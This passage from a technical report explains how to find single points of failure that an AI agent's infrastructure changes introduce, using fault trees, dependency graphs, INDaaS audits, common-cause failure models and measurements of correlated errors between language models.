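The fallback can also stop working without anyone deleting it. If the company keeps the login and the guide but nobody issues a refund by hand for a year, the clerks may forget how, or the payment website may change. No plan will list these changes. The analyst can record when someone last used the manual route successfully and treat it as doubtful after, say, six months.

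*An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that can represent people and organisations as well as equipment and software. Its nine types of dependency include "human" and "recovery". One example is a pump that someone must restart by hand after its controller fails.

### How accurately language models extract dependencies

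Much of the missing information is in manuals, contracts and procedures, which an LLM could read to draw a model of the system. Nurjahan and colleagues tested a version of this on documents about nine gas, water and electricity systems, three of them synthetic.

Three small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, read the same passages separately. Each first listed the components it found and then proposed dependencies between them, citing a passage for every claim. The framework checked each claim against its passage, matched different names for the same component, and kept everything a person might still want to review. But it accepted a dependency automatically only if it could identify the components at both ends.

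| Stage | Dependency claims remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the three models | 3,215 |
| Supported by the cited passage | 1,504 |
| Both ends matched automatically to known components | 403 |
| Valid under the framework's rules | 231 |
| After merging duplicates | 221 |

The researchers compared the framework's result with a reference they had made by hand, which contained 284 components and 102 dependencies. The framework recovered 197 of the components (69%) but only one dependency with the right components, direction and kind of relationship. The kind of relationship matters less in a search for single points of failure, and without that requirement the framework recovered four of the 102 dependencies.

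Most errors involved components that did not match the reference. With duplicates removed and relationship types ignored, there were 215 proposed pairs of components. In 150 pairs, neither component matched the reference, and in 45 only one did. Of the 20 pairs in which both matched, four were correct, two had the direction reversed, and 14 linked components that the reference did not link.

The scores probably understate what the models understood. The scoring required almost exact names, so "waste water treatment plant" did not match "wastewater treatment plant". The reference also left out ambiguous dependencies, so some claims counted as wrong may be true. The framework filtered out most claims before scoring, and Nurjahan and colleagues did not measure how many of those were correct. They also did not test large commercial models or measure how much human review would improve the result.

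Using several models also provided little cross-checking, because only six of the 221 dependencies came from more than one model. Requiring a majority of models to agree would have removed nearly all the dependencies, and accepting every claim would have left reviewers with many doubtful ones.

LLMs seem to do better at a related task in which they are given a dependency graph instead of having to build one. In *DRILS*, Etezadi, Darif and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs a proposed change to a car system's written requirements and asked which other requirements it would affect. The system found 87.1% of the affected requirements, and 76.3% of the requirements it flagged were actually affected. The graph raised a combined score of these two measures only from 77% to 81%, so most of the difference from Nurjahan and colleagues' results must have other causes. The two studies used different models,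 documents and scoring.

Neither study measured dependencies in a cloud system that an agent was about to change. Until someone does, it is safer to extract dependencies from plans and code where possible, and to have an LLM suggest others for a person to confirm.

### Evidence for each edge, and a label for the unknown

An analyst who combines plans, interviews and an LLM's suggestions will trust some edges more than others. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, proposes a way to record this for the steps of an agent's run. An edge is "observed" if the record of the run shows the access, "declared" if added logging reports it, and "inferred" if it rests on a stated assumption. The same grades would suit a company's systems with small adjustments:

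| Claim | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The support software needs the gateway | Declared | Reference in the Terraform plan |
| Vendor B can take over from vendor A | Observed | Test on 3 September |
| The clerks can still issue refunds by hand | Inferred | Old guide, no recent trial |
| Vendors A and B use separate data centres | Unknown | Neither vendor has replied |

Zhao notes that even an observed edge only shows access to a shared resource and does not prove reliance on it. For example, the support software may read a file every minute but work perfectly well without it.

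Zhao's experiments also give a reason to check edges individually. When Zhao used dependency graphs to predict which agent runs would fail, the real graphs did no better on average than altered graphs in which each step had the same number of dependencies, but on different earlier steps. The test could not have detected every difference, because two of the four measurements were bound to be the same in the real and altered graphs. But it shows that a graph with misplaced edges can still perform well on a summary score, even though a single misplaced edge can hide the gateway in a search for single points of failure.

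The "unknown" label marks edges that nobody has confirmed or ruled out. Without it, a missing edge looks like evidence that two components are independent. Terraform's export has this problem because, in its list of planned values, a value not known until the apply stage looks the same as one that does not exist. HashiCorp directs readers who need to tell them apart to a separate field that marks unknown values. For software inventories, CISA asks authors to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. It also says readers should be able to treat an unlisted component as absent, which is reasonable only if the inventory is complete.

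A model cannot include an "unknown" label for every possible link, however. Fifty components have 2,450 possible directed links between them, and most are not worth checking. A company could instead ask five questions about each component: who runs it, who pays for it, which credential opens it, who can reset that credential, and who could do its job by hand. That makes 250 questions, and the company labels any it cannot answer "unknown". The analyst can then search the model twice, once as if the unknown dependencies did not exist and once as if they did. If vendors A and B become a single point of failure only in the second search, because they might share a data centre, the company knows to ask them whether they do.

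## Finding the components whose failure alone is enough

The single points of failure in the "before" and "after" fault trees are the minimal cut sets with only one component. Finding them doesn't require listing every minimal cut set, which matters because the full list can be enormous.

### Why the full list is hard to get

Suppose a company can get answers from AI models by ten separate routes, each of which needs three components of its own. Answers stop only if every route fails, so a minimal cut set contains one component from each route. Ten routes give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, minimal cut sets and twenty give about 3.5 billion, but none of these sets is a single point of failure.

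Shared components make minimal cut sets harder to find. To find the cut sets of an AND gate, software combines every cut set of one input with every cut set of the other. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, one input fails if A3 fails or if A1 and A2 both fail, and the other fails if A4 fails or if A1 and A3 both fail. Combining them gives the cut sets {A3, A4}, {A1, A3}, {A1, A2, A4} and {A1, A2, A3}. The last is not minimal because it contains {A1, A3}, so the software has to detect and discard it.

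Zhai and colleagues describe extracting minimal cut sets as NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every case and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Existing methods typically take time that grows exponentially with the size of the tree in the worst case, according to *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026). INDaaS, which searches exhaustively, needed about 35 hours for a service with 30,528 components. Even finding one smallest cut set is NP-complete, a closely related kind of hardness, when components or gates feed several others, according to *A Near-Term Quantum Computing Approach for Hard Computational Problems in Space Exploration* (2012). Simple software can find one if each component appears only once in the tree, according to the same paper.

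Finding the smallest cut set is hard because its size isn't known in advance. A system with 100 components has 100 single components to try, 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion groups of ten. Single points of failure are cut sets of one component, so someone looking only for them can stop after the first 100 trials.

### One pass through the tree

Software can also run the hundred trials together. Starting at the bottom of the tree, it gives each node a set of the components whose failure alone makes that node fail:

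- A component's set contains only itself.
- An OR gate takes the union of its inputs' sets, meaning everything that appears in any of them.
- An AND gate takes the intersection, meaning only what appears in all of them.
- A gate that fails when at least k of its n inputs fail keeps whatever appears in at least k of their sets.

The set at the top lists the function's single points of failure. As *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga) notes, an OR gate is the case where k is 1 and an AND gate is the case where k equals n, so the last rule includes the two before it.

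Their survey has an example that uses all these gates. A computer stops if its bus fails or if both of its processing units fail. A processing unit fails if its processor fails, if the power supply fails, or if at least two of the three memory units fail. The two processing units share the power supply and the memory.

| Node | Calculation | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | In at least two of {M1}, {M2}, {M3} | Empty |
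| Processing unit 1 | Union of processor 1, power supply, memory's set | {processor 1, power supply} |
| Processing unit 2 | Union of processor 2, power supply, memory's set | {processor 2, power supply} |
| Both units fail | Intersection of the two sets above | {power supply} |
| Computer | Union with the bus | {power supply, bus} |

The original tree also has a condition at the top that a failure counts only while somebody is using the computer. This condition works like another input to an AND gate. If the software treated the condition as a component, the final intersection would be empty and the result would omit both single points. The analyst should therefore set such conditions to true before running the pass.

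Threshold gates are also easy to get wrong, because engineers usually state how many copies must work, while the rule uses the number that must fail. *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks* (Bibartiu, Dürr and colleagues, 2023) describes a database with seven copies that needs a majority of four. It stops when four copies fail, so k is 4. For other databases, the threshold depends on the operation. If reading a record requires any one of seven copies but saving it requires all seven, then k is 7 for reading and 1 for saving. Every copy is therefore a single point of failure for saving records but not for reading them.

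In Bibartiu and colleagues' example, one rack holds three of the seven copies, so it appears in only three of the seven sets and the voting gate drops it. But every client connects through a firewall in the same rack, so the rack goes back on the list, along with the firewall and the data centre that houses them.

### Why shared components do no harm

To see that the rule is exact, imagine that one component, e, has failed and everything else works. In symbols, the set at node v should be

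S(v) = { e : Φ({e}, v) = 1 }

where Φ({e}, v) is 1 if node v fails when e is the only failed component, and 0 otherwise. This holds for the components at the bottom, since e is the only one that has failed. If it holds for all the inputs of a gate, it also holds for the gate. An OR gate fails if e is in at least one input's set, an AND gate if e is in all of them, and a voting gate if e is in at least k. Repeating this step upwards eventually reaches the top.

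The argument holds even when branches share components. A power supply that appears in two branches has failed in both or in neither, and the rule treats it that way. The sets at the top are minimal, because none of these gates fails when every component works.

Caltais and colleagues also note that in trees built only from such gates, an extra failure never repairs anything. A single point of failure therefore stays one when other components are already down. This would not hold for a tree with NOT gates, where a second failure can restore the function.

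The pass takes little computing time because software follows each link in the tree once and handles at most as many items per link as there are components. With 1,000 components and 5,000 links, that is at most five million small steps, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

Fault trees cannot contain loops, but real systems sometimes do. *Sound and Complete Landmarks for And/Or Graphs* (Keyder, Richter and Helmert, 2010) is about automated planning, where a "landmark" is something that every successful plan has to achieve along the way. Its graphs describe what must be in place rather than what must fail, so the rules are swapped, with AND taking the union and OR the intersection. Keyder, Richter and Helmert show that these rules find exactly the landmarks, even in graphs with loops. The software starts with full sets everywhere except at the starting points and reapplies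 the rules until no set shrinks, which takes polynomial time.

Suppose the gateway cannot start until a login service is running, and the login service is reachable only through the gateway. Under Keyder and colleagues' rules, both sets stay full however often the software repeats the calculation. This usefully warns the company that it could not restart the two services if both stopped, even if they are running well today.

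### The gateway move, worked through

The ticket company's routes need slightly more detail here, with the model, the vendor's service and the key as three separate components.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Route A fails | {model A, vendor A, key A} | {model A, vendor A, gateway, master key} |
| Route B fails | {model B, vendor B, key B} | {model B, vendor B, gateway, master key} |
| Both routes fail (intersection) | Empty | {gateway, master key} |
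| Tickets go unanswered (union with support software) | {support software} | {support software, gateway, master key} |

The sets do not show how much downtime the move would cause. To estimate that, suppose each of the six original components is down 1% of the time, while the gateway and the master key are each down 0.1%. Suppose also that all failures are independent, which is often too optimistic. The agent did not change the support software, so the calculation can cover only the supply of model answers.

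Before the move, a route works with probability 0.99³, so it is down 2.97% of the time. Answers stop only if both routes are down:

Q(before) = (1 − 0.99³)² ≈ 0.088%

After the move, each route has only a model and a vendor of its own, but answers also need the gateway and the master key:

Q(after) = 1 − 0.999² × (1 − (1 − 0.99²)²) ≈ 0.239%

The company's time without answers rises from about 7.7 hours a year to about 21. This is because neither of the two new components has a backup, even though each is ten times as reliable as the components around it.

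The company would lose fewer answers after the move than before it if the gateway and the master key were each down less than about 0.024% of the time, or roughly two hours a year, because the move also removes two unreliable keys. A new single point of failure is a reason to examine a change, but it doesn't prove that the change makes the system worse.

The example also shows why probabilities need more care than sets. The two routes share a gateway, so they don't fail independently, and multiplying their probabilities of being down gives the wrong answer. Each route, with its gateway and key, is down 2.19% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.048%, or about four hours a year, which makes the move look like an improvement. The error is easy to fix here by handling the gateway and the master key separately, as Q(after) does, but *A Near-Term Quantum Computing Approach* describes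 the exact calculation as NP-hard in general.

### Comparing the two lists

To find out what the change has done, software subtracts one list from the other:

new single points = S(after) − S(before)

For the ticket company, this gives {gateway, master key}. The support software is not included because tickets already depended on it. Subtracting in the opposite order gives the single points of failure that a change removes, so an agent that restored the two direct routes would get credit for removing both single points of failure.

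The same subtraction finds the problem in Zhai and colleagues' storage database. After the routing change, one copy is unreachable if Agg1 or Core1 fails, and the other is unreachable if Agg2 or Core1 fails. The intersection of these two sets is {Core1}, which was not on the list before the change.

Both lists have to use the same names for the same things. If an agent replaces the master key with a fresh one, as it should from time to time, simply subtracting one list from the other shows the new key as an added single point of failure and the old key as a removed one. It is better to match components by role and report a replacement. The software should still show the replacement to a reviewer, since the new component may be harder to recover than the original.

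Each function also needs its own pair of lists.

#### An earlier warning

Some changes weaken a system without creating a single point of failure. Suppose the company has three separate routes, through vendors A, B and C, and the agent puts B and C behind a gateway. Before the change, answers stopped only if at least three components failed. Now they stop if the gateway and vendor A fail. The subtraction finds no new single point of failure, but if a later change also puts A behind the gateway, the gateway becomes one.

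The company can catch the first step by tracking the size of the smallest minimal cut set, which has shrunk from three components to two. CloudCanary lets an operator require that this set contain more than t components. With t set to 2, the change would fail that requirement.

In one test, Zhai and colleagues set the goal that it should take more than five component failures to bring down a deployment. They then killed four random components in each improved deployment, and no deployment failed. If the dependency model is right, four failures could not have been enough, so the test is mainly evidence that the model matched the system.

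An existing single point of failure can hide a change elsewhere in the function. The support software alone can stop the tickets, so the smallest cut set for the whole function has one component both before and after the change, and it doesn't show the drop from three to two. The analyst can avoid this by treating the known single points of failure as unable to fail, then finding the smallest cut set among the remaining components.

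Finding pairs takes more work than finding single points but is still manageable. The software gives one component a full set, which treats it as already failed, and repeats the pass. Any new single point at the top forms a pair with that component. A system of 1,000 components needs 1,000 passes to check them all. A drop from three to two in the number of failures needed to bring the system down is much more common and less serious than a new single point, and a company may have good reasons to stop paying for a third vendor.

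#### Functions with no "before"

If the agent builds something new, such as an order-tracking page for customers, there is no earlier list to subtract. Treating the missing list as empty makes nearly every component count as a new single point of failure, because first versions rarely have backups. This result is accurate but not very useful as a warning, since the company was already operating without the page.

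The analyst should first check whether the function is new. An agent might describe "automatic refunds" as a new service when two clerks have been issuing refunds for years. If the analyst defines the function by its result ("customers get their refunds"), the clerks' procedure is the "before", and the subtraction works as usual.

For a function that nobody performed in any form before, the company can replace the comparison with a fixed requirement, such as no single points of failure except the program itself. It can also accept the full list and use it as the starting point for later changes. Either way, the software should still compare the existing functions, because the agent might, for instance, have moved the ticket database to accommodate the new page.

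### How much each component matters

The subtraction treats every backup as equally good. If vendor B's service were down half the time, vendor A would still not be a single point of failure, although the company would lose about half its answers without A. Importance measures account for how reliable the backups are. Let Q be the probability that the function is down, Q(i failed) the same probability if component i has certainly failed, and Q(i working) the same probability if i is certainly working.

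The first of the component measures that Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, list is Birnbaum's:

B(i) = Q(i failed) − Q(i working)

If failures are independent, this is the probability that the other components are in a state where the function works if and only if i works. Caltais and colleagues call a component "critical" in such a state when the function still works but would stop if that component also failed.

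Risk achievement worth (RAW) is a ratio instead of a difference:

RAW(i) = Q(i failed) / Q

For the gateway, Q(i failed) is 1 and Q(i working) is about 0.0014, so B is 0.999. RAW is 1 divided by 0.00239, or about 418, so answers are about 418 times as likely to be unavailable if the gateway is known to be down. Multiplying B by the share of time a component is down gives the downtime the company would avoid if that component never failed.

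| Component | B | RAW | Hours saved a year if it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: any model, vendor or key | 0.029 | 34 | 2.6 |
| After: gateway or master key (each) | 0.999 | 418 | 8.7 |
| After: any model or vendor | 0.020 | 9 | 1.7 |

Fixing either component in a failing pair prevents the same outage, so the hours in the last column overlap and do not add up to the total.

RAW can mislead in a comparison between the two systems. Vendor A's RAW drops from 34 to 9 mostly because Q, the denominator, has risen, so the drop overstates how much less the company depends on A. RAW is also the same for every single point of failure, since Q(i failed) is always 1. If the master key were down ten times as often as the gateway, both would still have the same RAW, and only the hours saved would show which one to fix first.

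All these figures depend on failure rates. A company seldom knows the rate for a gateway its agent created this morning, and is even less likely to know the chance that a vendor closes its account. The subtraction needs no rates, so it makes sense to run it first. Importance measures are then most useful for ranking the components it finds, and for spotting components like vendor A that have only a poor backup.

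### The same idea in software packages

Researchers who study collections of free software developed a very similar test. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, consists of thousands of packages. Each package lists the others it needs, sometimes as alternatives, and some packages conflict, meaning that one computer can't have both. Abate, Boender and colleagues (2018), in *Strong Dependencies between Software Components*, call an installation "healthy" if every package in it has what it needs and no two conflict. Package p strongly depends on package q if at least one healthy installation contains p, and every healthy installation that contains p also contains q.

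If p strongly depends on q, then q is a single point of failure for having p. This can be true even when q is listed as one of two options. Suppose p needs either q or r, but r conflicts with p. Only q can then meet the requirement, so p strongly depends on q.

Fault trees cannot represent conflicts. If the ticket company's contracts forbid sending customers' data to vendor B, a tree that shows B as an alternative to A will wrongly imply that A is not a single point of failure. The analyst has to remove unusable alternatives before applying the one-pass rule.

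Abate and colleagues compared strong dependencies with the direct links that packages declare, using Debian 5.0, the release of February 2009, with 22,311 packages.

| Package | Packages that name it directly | Packages that strongly depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| gcc-4.3-base | 43 | 20,128 |
| libc6 | 10,442 | 20,126 |
| ncurses-bin | 1 | 7,721 |
| libx11-data | 1 | 6,693 |

For most packages the two counts rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the packages that matter here are the exceptions. Ranking packages by direct links would miss gcc-4.3-base, although about 90% of the collection cannot be installed without it. Counting references in the ticket company's configuration would also miss the gateway, which only the support software mentions.

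Strong dependencies are harder to compute than single points of failure in a fault tree, because conflicts between packages make even deciding whether one package is installable NP-complete. Testing every pair would have required solving nearly 500 million such problems. Abate and colleagues avoided most of them by finding one healthy installation for each package, since anything missing from that installation cannot be a strong dependency of the package. They also counted a package as a strong dependency without testing it if a chain of requirements with no alternatives led to it. The calculation took about five minutes on a workstation of the time.

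Part of this shortcut also applies to an agent's changes. If the company has a complete record of how it successfully answered one ticket, only the components in that record can be single points of failure for answering such a ticket. But complete records are rare. For example, the log of one ticket will not include the yearly renewal of the master key.

Abate and colleagues also propose comparing a package's strong dependencies before and after an upgrade. An administrator who is moving to a new release of Debian and considering a newer web server could subtract the server's old strong dependencies from its new ones to see which upgrades the choice forces. Abate and colleagues report no trial of this application. They judge how risky an upgrade is using only the graph from before the upgrade, because they want to know what could break on the current machine, a question closer to blast radius.

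Their definition is looser than the ticket company's in one respect, because it counts alternatives anywhere in the Debian collection, including packages that are not on the machine. If p can use q or r, and only q is installed, p does not strongly depend on q, yet removing q breaks p until somebody installs r. Similarly, if a third vendor sold a suitable model but the ticket company had no account there, that vendor would not be a backup in a fault tree of the current system.

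## Backups that fail together

Before the gateway move, the ticket company went an estimated 7.7 hours a year without answers. That estimate assumes that vendors A and B fail independently. A common-cause failure, such as a power cut in a data centre they share, would make the true figure higher.

### How much a shared cause costs

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share, β, of each component's failures also strikes its backup, and that the rest are independent. If each of two backups is down a fraction q of the time, both are down together for about

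Q = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. Before the gateway move, each route was down 2.97% of the time. If one failure in ten is shared,

Q = 0.1 × 0.0297 + (0.9 × 0.0297)² ≈ 0.297% + 0.071% ≈ 0.37%

That is about 32 hours a year, over four times the 7.7 hours estimated for independent failures. Shared failures cause about four-fifths of those 32 hours. Even a β of 3% would nearly double the original estimate.

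Adding more backups of the same kind helps little. If failures were independent, three routes would all be down at once for only about 14 minutes a year. With a β of one tenth, they would all be down for 26 hours a year, because the third route doesn't protect against shared failures. The simple model assumes that a shared failure stops every backup, so the 26-hour estimate is too pessimistic if the third vendor avoids whatever A and B share.

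Shared failures also change the assessment of the gateway. The gateway and the master key have no backups, so β affects only the models and vendors behind them.

| Hours a year without answers | Independent failures | One failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 7.7 | 32 |
| After the move | 21 | 38 |
| Added by the move | 13 | 5 |

The move does less damage if the two vendors were already poor backups for each other. A reviewer who overestimates how independent they were will therefore blame the agent for downtime that the company already had.

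The share of one tenth is an assumption, and a company with two vendors will rarely have seen enough joint outages to replace it with a measurement. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) quotes Google's estimate that close to 37% of failures in its global storage system were correlated. That figure describes machines inside one company's system, so it is not a β for two separate vendors, but it makes one tenth look less extreme.

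If the company knows what its vendors share, it should put that item in the fault tree under both routes instead of relying on β. The one-pass search will then list the shared data centre as a single point of failure, so the company knows what to fix. β is better kept for shared causes nobody has identified, and the analyst should lower it when adding known ones to the tree.

### What two AI vendors may share

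| Shared item | How one event could affect both routes | How the company could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | A power or network failure in one place | Account settings, vendors' lists of subcontractors, a direct question |
| Identity provider (a service that checks logins) | Nobody can log in to either vendor's website | List the login that each administrator and program uses |
| Reseller | One closed account or unpaid bill | Invoices and contracts |
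| Chip supplier | A faulty driver update that both vendors install | Vendors' technical announcements, a direct question |
| Underlying model | Its maker withdraws it, or it has a flaw | Model documentation, licences, a comparison of wrong answers |

These items do not all belong in the same fault tree. If the support software already holds valid keys, the identity provider belongs with the things a repair depends on. Similarly, if a chip supplier halts deliveries, the chips already running keep working. The halt could limit a vendor's ability to grow or repair its data centres over months, so it matters little to a function that the company defines by fifteen-minute outages.

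A shared underlying model is the hardest shared dependency to find from paperwork. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendors' names weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on common base models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on a public leaderboard. Two of them, Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3, both answered about 22% of the multiple-choice questions wrongly, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

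The ticket company could run a similar test by sending both vendors a few hundred hard questions with known answers. If the vendors made nearly identical mistakes, the company would have reason to ask whether they use the same model, though the mistakes alone would not prove it.

### Two outages that reached the backup

Zhai describes a storm in Dublin that knocked out a local power source and its backup generator. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region were both unavailable for many hours. Suppose a company had earlier added Microsoft as a backup for Amazon, with both services in Dublin. A check that recorded only the vendors' names would have counted two independent routes. If the check had also recorded the region, which customers can usually see, a reviewer would have had reason to ask whether the services shared power. Even an analyst who knew about the power source might have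 missed the danger, because a fault tree that treats the mains and the generator as alternatives must also include the storm as a cause that disables both.

The other outage happened inside a single vendor, Amazon, on 22 October 2012. It is the main example in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*, by Zhai, Chen and colleagues. A bug on one server in Amazon's disk-storage service made many virtual machines fail together, including machines that customers had set up to back each other up. A customer checking the earlier change that added a second machine would have seen no part shared by the two, because the storage server was hidden inside Amazon.

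Amazon itself was better placed to spot the risk. Zhai speculates that an audit might have led its operators to notice how much depended on that one server. The audit would not have revealed the bug, but finding a single point of failure only requires knowing what stops if the server fails.

### How INDaaS looks for shared parts

INDaaS (Independence-as-a-Service), which Zhai and colleagues presented in 2014, audits backups before they fail. An operator names the servers that should back each other up and the programs on them that matter. Existing tools then collect three kinds of dependency: one infers network links from traffic, one lists each machine's hardware, and one lists the software packages that each program needs. INDaaS stores the results in a common format. For example, this line records that server S1 reaches the internet through one switch and one router:

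```
<src="S1" dst="Internet" route="ToR1,Core1"/>
```

Zhai also wrote a network collector, NetAcq, that sends requests to a service and watches the resulting traffic. To separate real dependencies from noise, NetAcq gives each link from A to B a confidence score:

C(A→B) = log w(A→B) / log w(A)

Here w(A) is how often anything accesses A, and w(A→B) is how often traffic flows from A to B. NetAcq keeps a link if the score exceeds 0.5, so w(A→B) must exceed the square root of w(A). If something accesses the gateway 10,000 times, a link from it needs more than 100 flows to count. NetAcq would discard rare but essential links, such as the one used for the yearly renewal of the master key.

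INDaaS then builds a fault tree from the top down. An AND gate joins the servers that back each other up. Under each server, an OR gate joins its network, hardware and software failures. Alternative network paths are joined by an AND gate. INDaaS treats every listed software package as necessary, so it can overstate the risk if a program can run without one.

#### Exact search and sampling

INDaaS can look for the minimal cut sets with the exhaustive search or with a faster method based on random sampling. In each round, the software flips a coin for every component to decide whether it has failed, then works up the tree to see whether the function stops. If it does, the software records all the failed components as a group. The group may include components that had nothing to do with the failure, so the method does not guarantee minimal sets.

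Zhai calculates how long sampling takes if the coins are fair and the software has to hit each minimal set exactly, with no other failures. For t sets in a system of k components, the expected number of rounds is

2ᵏ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t)

A system with five components that stops when any three fail has ten minimal sets, and finding them all takes about 94 rounds. If the number of sets stays at ten, each extra component doubles the number of rounds, so a system with thirty components takes about three billion.

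Sampling did far better in the experiments than this formula suggests, though Zhai does not explain why. On a simulated data centre with 4,176 devices, a million sampling rounds found 92% of the minimal cut sets in 90 minutes, while the exhaustive method took over 17 hours. On the largest data centre, with 30,528 devices, sampling found about 90% within three hours. The cut sets it missed could include a single point of failure. The one-pass method is a better choice for anyone who needs only single points of failure.

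#### Comparing secret lists

Neither method works if the vendors refuse to reveal their components. For that case, INDaaS lets them count what they have in common without showing each other their lists. With two vendors, it works like this:

1. Each vendor lists its components under standard names, using internet addresses for routers and names with version numbers for software packages.
2. Each converts every name into a fixed-length code, encrypts the codes with its own key, shuffles them and sends them to the other.
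3. The other vendor encrypts the codes again with its own key, shuffles them again and returns them.
4. The vendors share the doubly encrypted lists and count the codes that appear on both.

This works because the order of encryption doesn't matter. Each vendor encrypts a code M by raising it to a secret power (K for one vendor, J for the other) and keeping the remainder after division by a large shared number. Since (Mᴷ)ᴶ and (Mᴶ)ᴷ leave the same remainder, a component that both vendors use ends up with the same code on both lists. The shuffling hides which component it was.

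INDaaS then divides the number of components the two lists share by the number of different components across both lists, a measure called Jaccard similarity. Zhai and colleagues give an example with three clouds. Cloud A uses internet provider A and power sources A and B. Cloud B uses internet provider B and the same two power sources. Cloud C uses internet provider B and power source C. A and B share two of four components and score 0.5, B and C score 0.25, and A and C score 0, so A and C are the best pair.

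A score of zero is reassuring if the lists are complete, but other scores are hard to interpret. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 components and share only a power source. Their score is 1/1,999, or about 0.0005, but losing that power source would stop both. Two other vendors with lists of the same length might share 500 harmless software libraries and score 0.33. The version numbers are also a problem, because two versions of a library count as different components even if both contain the same flaw.

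The method also relies on vendors to submit honest lists and not to collude. Zhai acknowledges that a vendor could look more independent by leaving components out, and suggests that vendors sign and keep their data so that an outside authority can occasionally inspect it. With three vendors, each holding a list of 100,000 components, the computation takes each vendor only about 200 seconds.

#### What the case studies found

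Zhai tried INDaaS on three small cases. The first used the layout of a real data centre, where a hypothetical operator wanted to keep copies of a service on two racks. Only 27 of the 190 possible pairs had no unexpected shared component, so the operator would have had a 14% chance of picking one of them at random.

The second case is the closest to the ticket company's. Zhai's team built a small cloud with four servers and ran two copies of a storage program on it. The management software, OpenStack, picks randomly among the least busy machines, and it put both copies on the same server, although nobody had asked for that. Both copies worked, but INDaaS listed that server and a switch as single points of failure and recommended splitting the copies between two servers.

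In the third case, Zhai assigned four database programs to four imaginary vendors and compared their software packages privately. MongoDB and CouchDB were the most independent pair, with a similarity of 0.14, while Riak and MongoDB scored 0.51. No real vendors exchanged lists, so the test shows that the computation works but not that vendors would agree to take part.

All three cases concern servers and databases, not AI vendors or an agent's proposed changes. Their audits also check a system at only one moment. According to the abstract of the CloudCanary paper, *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017), such audits miss causes of failure introduced by later updates. If an agent edits the system all day, two servers that were independent in the morning may share a switch by the evening.

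### When the backup is another model

If vendor A goes down and the support software switches to B, it doesn't matter whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes, because B will be wrong about as often as usual. Shared mistakes matter if the company uses B to check A's replies, or if it defines the function as answering tickets correctly. Software can detect that A has stopped responding, but it won't switch to B when A gives a confident wrong answer.

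Researchers have measured shared mistakes much more thoroughly than shared outages. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs.

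More recent models also make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one test set, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

For rare failures, the correlation between two components' failures is nearly equal to β, so 0.56 can be compared directly with the one tenth assumed for outages. If models A and B are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have that correlation, B is also wrong in about 60% of the cases where A is. A company that used B to check A would miss most of A's mistakes if B judged each case the way it would have answered it.

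Choosing a model from a different company doesn't solve the problem. In the same study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40). Pairing one of these leading models with a much smaller open model reduced the correlation to 0.07. However, the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so they would have raised many false alarms.

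#### Whether voting helps

Some companies ask several models and take the majority answer. Hossain and colleagues estimate how much independent evidence n models provide with

n(eff) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average error correlation. For the three leading models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the average single model at 92%. On a second test set, about safety, the vote did worse than the average model, at 68% against 71%. A similar calculation in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

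*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

Voting has worked better on programs, and those results are more relevant to coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 48 versions of a program from the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

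Even so, combining three versions by majority vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain probably came from outvoting a few bad programs, since 27 of the 48 versions never failed and the worst failed over 10,000 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that voting among three versions gave 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given, but only 27% when all three versions came from the same model.

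#### What these correlations leave out

Some of the agreement comes from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that models sometimes agreed on a "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. Similarly, an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three older models on 568 questions about future events, and part of that correlation would remain even if the models reasoned quite differently.

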